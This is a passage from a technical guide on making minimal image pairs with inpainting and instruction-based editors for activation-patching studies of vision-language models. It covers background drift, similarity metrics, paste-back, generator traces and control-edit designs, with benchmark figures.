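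In InstructPix2Pix, the source image enters through a fixed channel. FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2, two later editors from Black Forest Labs, put it in the same sequence as the text. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence in FLUX.2, which contains tokens for the instruction and the source image, along with noisy tokens that will become the edited image. All of these tokens exchange information through attention, so any part of the edited image can draw on any part of the source image.

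Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editor from Alibaba, encodes the source image twice, once with a vision-language model to capture what it shows and once with an autoencoder to capture how it looks. Google's Gemini image models also take an image and an instruction, but they are proprietary, and researchers use them through an online interface.

These editors generate the whole output, including the parts that should stay the same. To study how FLUX.2 carries over the source image, Ge and colleagues blocked attention between groups of its tokens. When they stopped the instruction's tokens from attending to the source image, the source's colour and style usually failed to reach the result, but in one example a bathroom stayed the same. When they instead stopped the new image's tokens from attending to the source image, the editor produced a different bathroom.

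The exact appearance of a scene therefore seems to depend on direct attention from the new image to the old one, while the text can convey general properties. Direct attention matters more for a minimal pair, because a description like "a street with brick houses" fits countless streets. Attention can reproduce a particular street very closely, but this design doesn't guarantee that the pixels will match.

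### Scores for following instructions and preserving the image

*DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities separately on 1,889 edits to small objects in cluttered photographs. Instruction following has four grades: the editor failed to change the intended object, took the wrong action, changed the object more than requested, or made a flawless edit. Visual consistency covers the rest of the image, and its grades are a completely different scene, several errors, one error, and no errors. The scores below are out of 100. The first two columns average seven types of edit equally, and the last two cover the 699 colour changes.

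| Editor | Instruction following | Visual consistency | Instruction following, colour | Visual consistency, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 49.0 | 82.1 | 49.2 | 84.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 45.3 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| Step1X-Edit | 42.7 | 68.1 | 42.7 | 73.1 |
| UniWorld-V2 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 45.3 | 65.1 |
| UniREdit-Bagel | 38.0 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| Bagel-Think | 35.6 | 86.4 | 39.8 | 84.7 |
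| OmniGen2 | 24.3 | 59.8 | 22.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen-Edit | 17.0 | 66.5 | 18.8 | 70.2 |
| MagicBrush | 15.3 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 13.8 | 51.0 | 10.7 | 50.7 |

A model can score high on consistency by failing to edit the image. Bagel-Think has the highest consistency score in the table partly because it tends to leave the image unchanged when it can't find the object, whereas GPT-Image-1 often alters something else. A usable pair needs a correct edit and an intact background in the same image, and separate averages don't show how often that happens.

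Even a perfect consistency score doesn't show that an edit is clean enough for patching, because the grading rules ignore changes in overall texture, grain or lighting. An edit that faintly tints the whole street loses no points. Gemini-3-Pro was also the judge, so it graded its own edits. Hong and colleagues gave it reference images and human-drawn boxes, and this method agreed with human ratings better than the others they tried.

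The errors they show resemble those in the red car example. One editor correctly turned a red bus yellow but altered the lettering on its windows and the icons on its body. UniWorld-V2, told to make a blue dustpan red, also turned its black handle red, changed its shape and removed the broom beside it. Gemini-3-Pro, asked to change a small scarf in the background, edited an object in the foreground instead. Changing the number of objects was the hardest task, with a best score of 18, although the benchmark has only 24 examples of it.

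These objects are much smaller than the parked car. According to the benchmark's summary, they cover 1 to 10 per cent of the image, but according to its detailed statistics, most cover less than 1 per cent. An object that small takes up fewer than six of the 576 visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, while a car of ten by five patches covers nearly 9 per cent of the image. Most of the stronger editors did better on larger objects, so the scores probably understate how well they would recolour the car. The scores also predate newer systems such as Qwen-Image-3.0 and include no FLUX model.

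### A production run with Qwen-Image-3.0

Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) provide figures for the newer editor in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*. To train small VLMs to rely on the relevant part of a picture, they needed pairs of images for which the same question has different answers. Starting from 5,079 multiple-choice questions about images, they asked a VLM to pick a wrong answer that one local edit could make true, and to write the instruction for that edit.

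Their prompt allows a change to only one object or attribute, and rules out changes of viewpoint and changes to details too small to see clearly. The instruction must state what is in the image now and where, what it should become, and what must stay the same. For the red car, it might read: "The car parked at the kerb is red. Repaint its bodywork dark green, with the same glossy finish. Keep its shape, size and position, the windows, wheels and number plate, the road, the houses, the framing and the light."

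Qwen-Image-3.0 then made the edits. Sun and colleagues report that editing succeeded for 4,396 of the 5,079 samples (86.6 per cent), took 16.94 hours with two parallel workers, and cost about 643 RMB. They never define "succeeded", and their other name for this stage, "image-edit validation", could mean anything from receiving a file to passing a rough check. Some of the missing 683 may be questions for which the planning model found no suitable edit, since it was allowed to decline.

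A second VLM then checked whether the answer had changed in each pair and the rest of the scene had stayed the same. It accepted 2,959 pairs, which is 67.3 per cent of the edited images and 58.3 per cent of the original samples. The planning model rewrote the instructions for rejected pairs, so the final count may include second attempts. The cost was about 0.15 RMB for each successful edit and 0.22 RMB for each accepted pair. At these prices, checking the pairs is likely to take more effort than making them.

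The edited images in the accepted pairs are still easier than the source images. Qwen3.5-4B, a small VLM, answered 62 per cent of the test questions correctly on the source images and 79 per cent on the edited ones. DeepSeek-V4.1, a far larger model, scored 54 and 80 per cent. The editor may draw the new attribute more conspicuously than the photograph showed the old one. The filter could also explain the gap, because it accepted a pair only if a VLM recognised the edit.

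A patching study that keeps only pairs where the model answers correctly for both images would lose many of the accepted pairs. Qwen3.5-4B did so in 48 per cent of the test pairs. If that rate held for all accepted pairs, little more than a quarter of the original 5,079 samples would be usable with this model.

### Instruction or mask?

Inpainting is clearly better at keeping an edit local. If the program pastes the source pixels back outside the mask, those pixels are identical by construction. An instruction-based editor may return a street that looks the same but differs slightly at every pixel, so the researcher needs to measure how much the background changed. Its output can also have different dimensions. In Sun's run, Qwen-Image-3.0 returned images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so a photograph that wasn't square would come back cropped or stretched. Its visual tokens would then no longer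 line up with those of the source image unless the researcher cropped or stretched the source in the same way.

The instruction-based editor has more information about the object than an inpainting model does, because its input includes the red car's dents, door handles and highlights. It can in principle change only the paint, but the altered bus lettering shows that it sometimes changes other details too. DLEBench compares instruction-based editors only with one another, so its results don't show whether an inpainting model would have preserved the bus better.

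Hong and colleagues combined the two approaches to make their reference images, because even the best editing models often missed small objects in a full photograph. Annotators drew a box around the object, Gemini-3-Pro edited an enlarged crop, and the result went back into the photograph. This limited the edit to the crop while still showing the model the original object. Crops of small objects included proportionally more of the surroundings, because tight crops led to visible borders and mismatched shapes. People checked every result and allowed up to three new attempts before discarding a sample.

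Editing the whole image at once can make the result more realistic. In a landscape edited by Brooks and colleagues, adding boats also produced ripples in the water, and a new skyline was reflected in the lake. Similarly, when this kind of editor turns a car green, it can also turn the car's reflection in a shop window green. But because it can change any part of the image, it can also make correlated changes that aren't part of the target attribute.

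Some edits are hard to express with a mask. Changing the light from noon to evening affects every surface, so the mask would have to cover the whole image and would protect nothing. Making a lying dog stand up requires a mask that extends beyond the dog's outline, and the generator must also preserve its coat and markings. Moving a cup from the left of a plate to the right requires erasing it and drawing the same cup again. InstructPix2Pix mostly failed at such rearrangements. Sun's accepted pairs include changes of position and posture, which suggests that newer editors can make some of these changes, but DLEBench doesn't test moving or rotating objects.

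These pairs also limit what a researcher can patch. After the cup has moved, the tokens at its old position show tablecloth, so tokens at the same position no longer correspond. After a change of light, nearly every visual token differs, so there is no small region to patch. If the two images are the same size, the words of the question keep their positions in both runs, so the researcher can still patch the states at those positions.

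## Unintended changes in the background

Even when an editor turns the car green and keeps its shape, it usually changes the road and houses slightly. This is background drift, an unintended change outside the region the researcher wanted to edit. It may be a slight loss of texture, a street shifted three pixels to the left, or a missing road sign. These changes have different causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

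### What the autoencoder loses

An inpainting program that uses latent diffusion encodes and decodes the whole photograph, so it alters pixels that the mask should protect. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, compared 30,000 photographs with inpainted versions from three older generators. In one example, the mask covered only a person's nose, but the area around the eye was distorted too.

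To find the cause, they passed photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without editing them. This alone reproduced 97 per cent of the change in the background's frequency spectrum, which describes how an image divides into coarse shapes and fine detail. The denoising steps added only 1.6 per cent. The error correlated strongly (0.94) with the amount of fine detail in the photograph, so a plain wall is reproduced more accurately than foliage or lettering. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest*, a 2026 paper on synthetic training data, notes that errors are larger for small, rare objects.

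The edit itself can also change the background through the decoder. Bradbury and Zhong calculated that one cell of FLUX's compressed grid can affect an area 536 pixels wide in the decoded image. Repainting the cells that cover the car can therefore slightly change the kerb, even if the kerb's own cells stay the same.

### Redrawn streets and repeated edits

Instruction-based editors redraw the entire street, so the new image may also be slightly shifted, cropped or enlarged. Enlarging a 1,024-pixel-wide image by 1 per cent around its centre moves objects near the left and right edges by about five pixels. Colours and sharpness can change too. In *ACEdit* (2026), FLUX.2 Klein, a smaller FLUX editor, gradually shifted the colours and lost detail over long editing sessions, even though most of the instructions were "keep the image as is".

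Such errors accumulate when each edit starts from the previous output. *MT Forcing* (2026) tested the editor SenseNova-U1.5 over eight successive edits. Matching points in the images shifted by 6.34 pixels on average, and a score for resistance to drift fell from 4.09 after the first edit to 3.03 after the eighth. The paper's training method reduced the shift to 0.74 pixels and kept the score above 4.2. *MTEdit* (2026) found growing visual drift over eight edits in most of the editors it compared, including commercial ones.

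Researchers making minimal pairs can avoid this accumulation by starting every edit from the source image. If the source shows a red car and they want a green one and a blue one, they can make both edits to the source instead of turning the green car blue. They can also return to the source after a failed attempt, since correcting the failed output would add a second round of drift. A single edit can still move objects. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026), one experimental variant of the editor changed an aircraft's position and orientation at the first edit.

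### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS outside the mask

Three measures are common for comparing the backgrounds of two images. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. With values between 0 and 1:

PSNR = 10 × log10(1 / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a closer match. At 20 decibels (dB), the typical error is 10 per cent of the full brightness range, and at 30 dB it is about 3 per cent.

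The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, x and y:

SSIM = [(2μxμy + c1)(2σxy + c2)] / [(μx² + μy² + c1)(σx² + σy² + c2)]

Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is the variance, σxy measures how much the two patterns vary together, and c1 and c2 are small constants that keep the division stable. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

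LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network trained on images and measures the distance between the resulting features. Its developers fitted it to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, so lower is better.

A simplified example shows how misleading PSNR can be. Suppose the background is 512 by 512 pixels, and the autoencoder has already caused an MSE of 0.001. Railings fill half of the background. Their bars and gaps are each eight pixels wide and differ in brightness by 0.4. If the image shifts sideways by two pixels, a quarter of the pixels in the railings change by 0.4, which adds 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.02 to the MSE. Now suppose that instead of the shift, a road sign disappears. The sign is 16 by 16 pixels and differs in brightness by 0.4 from the wall behind it. It covers 1/1,024 of the background, so its disappearance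 adds only 0.00016 to the MSE.

| Change to the background | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error only | 0.0010 | 30.0 dB |
| Autoencoder error and a two-pixel shift | 0.0210 | 16.8 dB |
| Autoencoder error and a missing sign | 0.0012 | 29.4 dB |

The shift lowers PSNR by 13 dB without changing the meaning of the scene, while losing the sign lowers it by 0.6 dB. SSIM also falls sharply after small shifts. Because SSIM and LPIPS are averages too, they can change very little when a small object disappears.

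How a program applies the mask also affects the scores. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026) blanks out the edited region in both images but still divides the error by the total number of pixels, which raises the PSNR by 3 dB if the mask covers half the image. Its SSIM windows that cross the edge of the mask also partly measure the edge itself. *SatEdit* (2026) calculates PSNR and SSIM from brightness alone, which would miss a colour shift that leaves brightness unchanged, a serious gap in a study of colour.

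A map of the differences is better than their average for finding a missing sign. *Edit Spillover as a Probe* (2026) slightly blurs both images to suppress compression noise, marks the pixels outside the edit box that changed by more than a threshold, and groups neighbouring marked pixels into regions. It discards regions smaller than 100 pixels, so the 256-pixel sign would be large enough to keep.

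### Aligning the images before comparing them

To separate a shift from other changes, the researcher can align the images before calculating the scores. *GIDE* (2026) uses a method that works roughly as follows:

1. A program finds distinctive points, such as window corners, in both images.
2. It matches the points that look alike.
3. From the matches, it estimates one affine transformation, a combination of shifting, scaling, rotating and skewing.
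4. It applies this transformation to the edited image and compares the backgrounds.

The points should come from outside the mask, so that changes to the car don't affect the estimate. One transformation can't correct a street in which the houses moved left and the kerb moved right. For such cases, *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement* (2026) uses optical flow, which estimates a separate movement for each pixel, and then matches the overall colour and contrast. Optical flow can't correct invented texture or recover parts of the street that the editor cropped.

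The original pair is still misaligned even if it scores well after alignment, so the researcher should also record the size of the shift and either use the realigned image in the experiment or reject the pair. Realignment usually calculates new pixel values between the old ones, which softens the image slightly. Moving the image by a whole number of pixels avoids this.

### How well recent editors preserve the background

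Xu, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *MaskFlow*, measured SSIM and LPIPS outside the mask on their own benchmark. These are their results for general scenes:

| Editor | SSIM outside the mask | LPIPS outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| MaskFlow with Qwen-Image | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen-Image inpainting | 0.916 | 0.044 |
| BAGEL | 0.881 | 0.138 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.861 | 0.105 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.791 | 0.125 |
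| Qwen-Image, instruction-based | 0.743 | 0.179 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.607 | 0.182 |

The Qwen-Image results support the earlier argument for masks, since inpainting preserved the background much better than editing from an instruction. But the benchmark's instructions omit the target's location because the mask is supposed to show it. An editor that uses the mask poorly may change the wrong object, which would count as background damage.

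*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo et al., 2025) tested editors on 900 samples that require physically realistic changes. The overall PSNR is a poor guide for minimal pairs because it includes edits that should change the whole image, such as turning summer into winter. The results for local changes, such as wetting or melting one object, are more relevant. Accuracy here is the share of questions about the edit's physical effects that a VLM judge answered as expected.

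| Editor | PSNR outside the edited region | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 30.5 dB | 49% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 28.5 dB | 66% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 25.7 dB | 48% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.3 dB | 70% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 23.0 dB | 72% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 20.3 dB | 55% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 15.0 dB | 59% |

Bagel's PSNR may be high partly because it failed to make some edits, and the same may be true of Bagel-Think's consistency score in DLEBench. When the instruction described the expected result in full, Bagel's accuracy across all categories rose from 45 to 66 per cent, but it preserved the background much less well, with PSNR falling from 28.4 to 15.2 dB. PSNR fell much less for FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, so researchers should test detailed instructions on their chosen editor.

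Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. BAGEL's SSIM was 0.881 in Xu's test, but Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026), in *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, measured 0.960 on another benchmark, GIE-Bench. They also measured 0.805 for the smaller FLUX.2 Klein model and 0.939 for the larger one.

In their main experiment, Troeshestova and colleagues withheld the source image from the editor for a few denoising steps. With the smaller model, this reduced SSIM outside the mask from 0.805 to 0.781, but a VLM judge's rating of preservation hardly changed (from 7.65 to 7.57 out of 10). They conclude that SSIM mainly detected small displacements and that the judge's rating is closer to what a viewer would notice. Judging edits by what a viewer would notice is reasonable for ordinary photo editing, but not for activation patching.

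### Pasting the source pixels back

The most direct remedy is paste-back, which copies the source pixels over everything outside the mask after decoding:

I_out = M × I_edit + (1 − M) × I_source

M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, so every pixel outside the mask is identical to the source. Nebioglu and colleagues found that paste-back raised whole-image SSIM from 0.851 to 0.950 and reduced LPIPS from 0.171 to 0.057 on indoor photographs. Some common tools can paste back automatically, for example with the "Only masked" setting in Automatic1111. The researcher should also save both images in the same format with the same settings, because different compression would make the backgrounds differ again.

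Paste-back can leave a visible seam. If the editor darkened the whole street slightly, the strip of road inside the mask stays darker than the source road around it. *PromptPack* (2026) optionally blurs the edge of the mask so the two images merge gradually. Pixels in the blurred band are no longer exact copies, and if the images are misaligned, a kerb that crosses the band can appear twice.

Poisson blending is another way to hide the seam. It keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels in the edited region but shifts the region's overall colour to match the source image at the border. Xu and colleagues warn that this can spread colour across the join. In the red-car pair, it could tint the new paint and so alter the target attribute. Xu and colleagues therefore use a modified version that also keeps the centre of the edited region close to the colours the editor produced, and apply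 it at every denoising step.

Paste-back also removes correct changes, such as a green reflection in the shop window, unless the mask includes them. If the editor has moved the car by three pixels, part of it may fall outside the mask and disappear, so the images have to be aligned before pasting.

### Reconstructing the source image or rejecting the pair

The researcher can also pass the source image through the same autoencoder and use the result in place of the source, rather than restoring the edited image's background. Both backgrounds then lose nearly the same detail, and there is no seam. This suits inpainting methods that keep the background cells fixed, but it can't correct a street that an instruction-based editor has redrawn. It also requires access to the autoencoder, which commercial services may not provide, and the clean run no longer uses the original photograph. Control edits,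 covered in the next section, apply the same idea to the whole generator.

If none of these remedies works, the researcher can reject the pair. Rejection wastes edits and can bias the collection. Autoencoders reconstruct detailed areas least accurately, so a strict limit on background error will remove more images of crowded streets than of plain ones, even though realistic clutter is a main reason for editing photographs.

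Filters for faulty masks can have a similar effect. *Edit-GRPO* (2026) discards samples if the edited region covers less than 1 per cent of the image, because this usually means the segmentation model failed to find the object. This rule would exclude most of the small objects in Hong and colleagues' benchmark.

### Why identical pixels still give different visual tokens

Even a perfect paste-back doesn't make the background's visual tokens identical. Some tokens differ before the vision encoder has done anything, because a patch at the edge of the mask contains both edited and original pixels. Shrinking the image to the encoder's input size also mixes pixels across that edge. The rest of the difference comes from attention inside the encoder. At each layer, a patch i receives a weighted mixture of information from all patches j:

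mixture_i = Σ_j a_ij × v_j, with a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Here v_j is the information from patch j, and s_ij measures how relevant that information is to patch i. Because the exponential function is always positive, every patch gets at least a little weight. Suppose a patch of kerb gives each of the car's 50 patches a weight of 0.001. Together, the car's patches make up 5 per cent of the kerb patch's mixture. When the car turns green, the kerb patch's vector therefore changes, even though its pixels haven't. In the next layer, the changed vector affects other patches.

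*How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how far the effect spreads. The researchers inpainted the centre of photographs, then ran the original and altered versions through ViT-Base, a standard vision encoder, to compare how its summary token distributed attention over the image patches. The differences grew in the deeper layers and were always larger inside the inpainted area than in the surroundings, which stayed comparatively stable.

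This suggests that an edit affects the car's tokens most and distant tokens much less. But the experiment measured attention from a summary token, not the visual tokens that a VLM passes to its language model. It also doesn't separate the spread of the edit from losses the autoencoder caused in the surroundings.

Researchers can check their own pairs by running both images through the VLM's encoder and measuring the distance between corresponding visual tokens, once with paste-back and once without. With paste-back, any difference in tokens far from the mask comes from the edited region. If the distances are much larger without paste-back, background drift is adding to them. The results also show how far the edit reaches beyond the car, which helps researchers choose which tokens to patch.

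## Traces left by the image generator

Paste-back restores the street, but the generator still drew the green car. A generator trace is a visible or invisible sign that a generator produced some of the pixels. If the source image is a photograph, only the edited image has such traces. So if a hundred pairs all turn photographed red cars green, only the green cars have traces. A part of the VLM that responds differently to the two images may be responding to the color or to the traces, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't show which.

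### Visible and invisible traces

Visible traces include a hand with six fingers, a shop sign whose letters don't form words, and a seam around the edited area. People can spot these and reject the image. Some traces are typical of one generator. In *TGIF2*, a dataset of inpainted photographs, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) found that SDXL discolours the whole image. The mismatch with the original pixels was so obvious that they made no SDXL versions with the inpainted area pasted back into the original photograph.

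One invisible trace is a loss of very fine detail. Every camera sensor leaves a faint, fixed pattern of noise in its photographs. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error does best by returning roughly the average of all images that compress to the same grid. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so the decoded image is slightly smoother than the photograph. Nebioglu and colleagues also found regular, grid-like patterns in the frequency spectra of inpainted images, which photographs lack.

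People don't reliably spot these traces by eye. In one test, 153 participants recognised 71.6 per cent of the photographs as real but only 63.8 per cent of the inpainted images as edited. After paste-back, the share of inpainted images they recognised as edited fell to 56.2 per cent, not far above guessing.

### How inpainting affects captions

A trace that people overlook could still affect a VLM. Yashwante and colleagues tested how inpainting affects image captions. They damaged part of an image, had a diffusion model repair it, and then compared a captioning model's output for the original and repaired images with reference texts. They did not train any of the models further, so only the repair varied.

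The images were damaged by blacking out a region, blurring it, or reducing it to four colours at low resolution with heavy compression. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and 3 each repaired all three kinds of damage, giving nine combinations of damage and generator. For ordinary photographs, the prompt was the original caption, so the goal was to restore what had been there.

The images came from six datasets:

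- 4,000 photographs from Flickr Entities
- 2,000 photographs from RefCOCOg, where the damage covered the object that the caption describes
- 1,000 medical images each from ROCOv2 and the Indiana chest X-ray collection
- line plots from TRUCE
- 500 music clips from GTZAN, converted into pictures of their sound frequencies

BLIP, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL wrote the captions, except for the music clips, which required specialised models. On the Flickr photographs, better repairs went with better captions from BLIP:

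| Measure of the repair | Correlation with caption quality |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | −0.95 to −0.91 |
| LPIPS | −0.91 to −0.86 |
| PSNR | 0.66 to 0.76 |
| SSIM | −0.17 to −0.02 |

Each correlation is calculated from only nine points, and one of them strongly affects the result. When Stable Diffusion 3 repaired blacked-out regions, its squared error was more than twice that of any other combination. LLaVA's captions lost 30 per cent of their SBERT score, which measures similarity in meaning, compared with 1 to 7 per cent for the other eight combinations. When the correlations are recalculated from the published averages without this point, the one between squared error and BLIP's SBERT score weakens from −0.91 to −0.31, and the one for LPIPS weakens from −0.86 to −0.52. The study left out each point in turn and found that the correlations with squared error, LPIPS and PSNR never changed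 sign, but this does not show that they stayed strong.

The RefCOCOg results are firmer because no single combination stands out and the correlation between squared error and the SBERT score is still about −0.9. The relationship also held for ROCOv2 and, less strongly, for the line plots. It disappeared for the chest X-rays and the music clips, even though repair quality varied widely. The reference texts for both were mostly stock phrases or genre names, and the models produced nearly the same text whatever the image looked like.

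These results don't isolate the effect of generator traces. In the examples Yashwante and colleagues show, a man becomes a woman and a plane becomes "a blue truck with a tail". The generator drew the wrong content, and the captioning model may have described it correctly. The best repairs left the Flickr captions almost as good as those for the original photographs, so traces alone need not change a caption much, though they could still change the model's internal states.

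For those, the evidence is the ViT-Base experiment described in the previous section. This encoder is separate from the captioning models. At each layer, the researchers calculated:

attention drift = Σ_j |a_j − a′_j|

Here a_j is the summary token's attention to patch j in the original image, and a′_j is its attention to the same patch in the repaired one. The drift grew in deeper layers and was greatest for blacked-out regions, where the generator had to produce the most new content. Attention became more concentrated in the middle layers and more spread out in the later ones. The encoder's summary vectors for repaired images that had blacked-out regions formed a group clearly apart from the originals, but the two groups were closer together when the damage was milder.

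A large difference in an encoder's late layers is weak evidence about colour, because repainting a region can cause such a difference even when the generator was asked to restore the original content.

### Where detectors find the traces

Programs that detect generated images can help locate the traces. Nebioglu and colleagues varied the object and the background separately and recorded how often one detector, Corvi2023, classified each version as fake:

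| Image | Classified as fake |
|---|---|
| Photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, with no edit | 91% |
| Inpainted image | 89% |
| Inpainted image with the original object pasted back | 88% |
| Inpainted image with the original background pasted back | 11% |
| Image inpainted by RePaint, which has no autoencoder | 10% |

The detector was responding almost entirely to the re-encoded background. Replacing the generated object with the real one made hardly any difference, but restoring the background caused the detector to miss most of the edits. Paste-back also reduced the accuracy of two commercial detectors from over 90 per cent to about 55 per cent. Without paste-back, edits from newer generators were only slightly harder to detect. Corvi2023's accuracy was 95 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92 per cent for SDXL and 88 per cent for FLUX.1 Fill.

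The edited region has traces of its own. A detector trained only on crops of this region was right 88.7 per cent of the time. A simple classifier applied to CLIP's image vectors reached 87.5 per cent when given only the region inside the mask. CLIP is also the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, so information that separates generated objects from photographed ones may well reach the language model. These results don't show whether the language model uses that information, and the classifier may partly have recognised misshapen objects rather than fine texture.

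Mareen and colleagues tested programs that try to mark the edited pixels, scoring each by F1, which is 1 if the marked area matches the mask exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap. CAT-Net scored 0.89 on images with paste-back but 0.02 when the generator had re-rendered the whole image. Such programs look for a boundary between areas that were processed differently, and re-rendering the whole image removes that boundary. This also explains how paste-back can cause Nebioglu's whole-image detectors to fail yet help CAT-Net.

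Even in a fully re-rendered image, the edited region differs slightly from its surroundings. Retraining a program called MMFusion on such images raised its score from 0.13 to 0.74. But the differences vary between generators. A version of MMFusion trained only on object edits by FLUX.1 models scored between 0.78 and 0.89 on other FLUX.1 object edits, but 0.10 on edits by Stable Diffusion 2.

Paste-back therefore has a drawback for minimal pairs, because it confines the traces to the patches that show the car. Researchers copy the tokens of those same patches to find out where the model represents the colour.

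### Regenerating both images

One way to keep generator traces from marking only the edited image is to generate both images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, which studies how VLMs respond to images that contradict what they learned in training. For example, a model shown a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs it has often answers "2". The study tested whether models do better when the prompt begins with other images and their correct answers. With 16 such examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 percentage points on the contradictory images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones.

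If the ordinary images had been photographs, any difference between the two groups could have come from the generator. Wang and colleagues therefore put the ordinary images through Gemini as well. For questions about leg counts, directions and spatial relations, they gave Gemini existing images and told it to reproduce the scene unchanged. For colours and shapes, they had it generate normal-looking animals and traffic signs, then edit them into unusual versions. Both groups went through the same human checks, and the team reduced all images to 512 by 512 pixels.

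This rules out a simple contrast between photographs and generated images, but the two groups were still produced differently. In the colour, shape and spatial tasks, the unusual images are edits of images that Gemini had already generated, so Gemini has processed them one more time than the others. In the direction task, only edited images show objects facing up or down, so direction and editing coincide completely.

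The main result is fairly safe from this problem because the study compares accuracy on the same images with and without examples in the prompt. The comparison between ordinary and edited images is less safe. Without examples, Qwen3-VL 32B answered 93 per cent of the direction questions correctly for ordinary images and 46 per cent for edited ones, and extra defects in the edited images could explain some of that gap.

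The same choice arises with the red car. A researcher can regenerate the photograph and then turn the regenerated car green, but the green version will have gone through the generator twice and the red version only once. Making both versions directly from the photograph puts each through the generator once, but the street may then change differently in each. With a mask, the researcher can avoid this by pasting the original street back into both.

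### Control edits

A control edit uses the same generator and procedure as the real edit but leaves the target attribute unchanged. For the red car, the researcher runs the inpainting model twice with the same mask, settings and seed, once with the prompt "a green car" and once with "a red car". After paste-back, both images show a generated car in the same photographed street. Smoothed paint, grid patterns and a seam around the car now occur in both images, so these traces can't explain a difference between the images unless they depend on the colour.

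The photograph is still useful as a third image, because comparing it with the red control shows how much the generator alone changes the VLM's answer. Passing the photograph through the autoencoder gives a control that takes less compute to make, but that control contains no newly generated texture.

Control edits can introduce differences of their own. The two generated cars may have different door handles or highlights, even with the same seed. An instruction-based editor may return an almost untouched image when told to make a red car red, but repaint the whole body when told to make it green. The researcher should measure how much each edit changed inside the mask, and discard the pair if the control edit changed far less than the other edit.

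### Editing in both directions

The researcher can also collect photographs of red cars and green cars, and change each car to the other colour. Half of the edited cars are then red and half are green, so a car's colour no longer indicates whether a generator drew it.

Suppose that c is the true effect of the colour on the logit difference, and that generation adds g_red to the logit difference for a red car and g_green for a green one. If these effects simply add up, the two kinds of pair give:

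photographed red − generated green = c − g_green

generated red − photographed green = c + g_red

average = c + (g_red − g_green) / 2

If the first comparison gives 6 and the second gives 8, the average is 7. When generation has the same effect on both colours, 7 is the true effect of the colour, and the traces lower the first result by 1 and raise the second by 1. A control edit would give c + (g_red − g_green), which is also correct when the two shifts are equal. When they differ, averaging the edits in both directions leaves half as much error as the control edit.

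However, the effects of the traces cancel only in the average. The images in each pair still differ in both colour and traces, so a patching map from a single pair is no cleaner than before. Reporting the two directions separately makes it easier to see how much the traces matter.

This design also requires photographs of both values, and some, such as photographs of green tigers, are hard to find. Wang's colour task partly works around this by using green on both unedited frogs and edited tigers, and mixing the other colours in the same way. Colour therefore isn't tied to editing across the set as a whole, but every green tiger is still an edit.

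### Repeating the study with a second editor

If a result depends on the fingerprint of one generator, it should weaken or disappear when another generator makes the edits. MMFusion failed to transfer from FLUX.1 to Stable Diffusion 2, which suggests that such fingerprints differ considerably. A result that holds with both generators is therefore less likely to come from traces specific to either one.

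This test can miss traces that the editors share. For example, Nebioglu and colleagues found that the autoencoder loses fine detail in SDXL and FLUX.1 as well as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two latent diffusion editors are therefore not fully independent. For brightly coloured cars, shifting the hue in ordinary photo software is a better comparison because it uses neither an autoencoder nor generated texture.

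### When traces depend on the target value

All of these designs work best if the generator leaves the same traces whatever it draws. That is doubtful for rare attributes, which are harder to generate. In Wang's study, two annotators who didn't know the intended answer checked every image. An edit passed only if both chose the intended answer and found no serious defect, such as a visible editing boundary, a break in texture or legs that were hard to tell apart.

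| Edited attribute | Candidates | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 302 | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| Spatial relation | 208 | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| Direction | 158 | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Colour | 135 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Shape | 133 | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| All | 936 | 54.5% | 45.5% |

Wang and colleagues think the low rates are consistent with a preference for familiar attributes and arrangements. The figures combine wrong answers, ambiguous images and poor quality, so they don't show how often the generator left visible traces. The result for colour edits is encouraging, since nearly nine in ten passed even though the requested colours were unnatural for the animals.

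A five-legged dog is a harder case. The control edit reproduces a four-legged dog, which the generator can draw easily, while the real edit adds a leg that the generator may attach badly or blend into the others. The two images then have different traces because they show different numbers of legs. Human checks remove the worst failures, but an accepted image may still have odd texture where the fifth leg joins the body. Editing in both directions would require a photograph of a five-legged dog, and a second editor may also draw the fifth leg badly.

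If the research question allows it, the researcher can choose values that are about equally common, such as black and silver cars rather than white and purple ones. The researcher can also use several target colours and check whether the same parts of the model respond to each.

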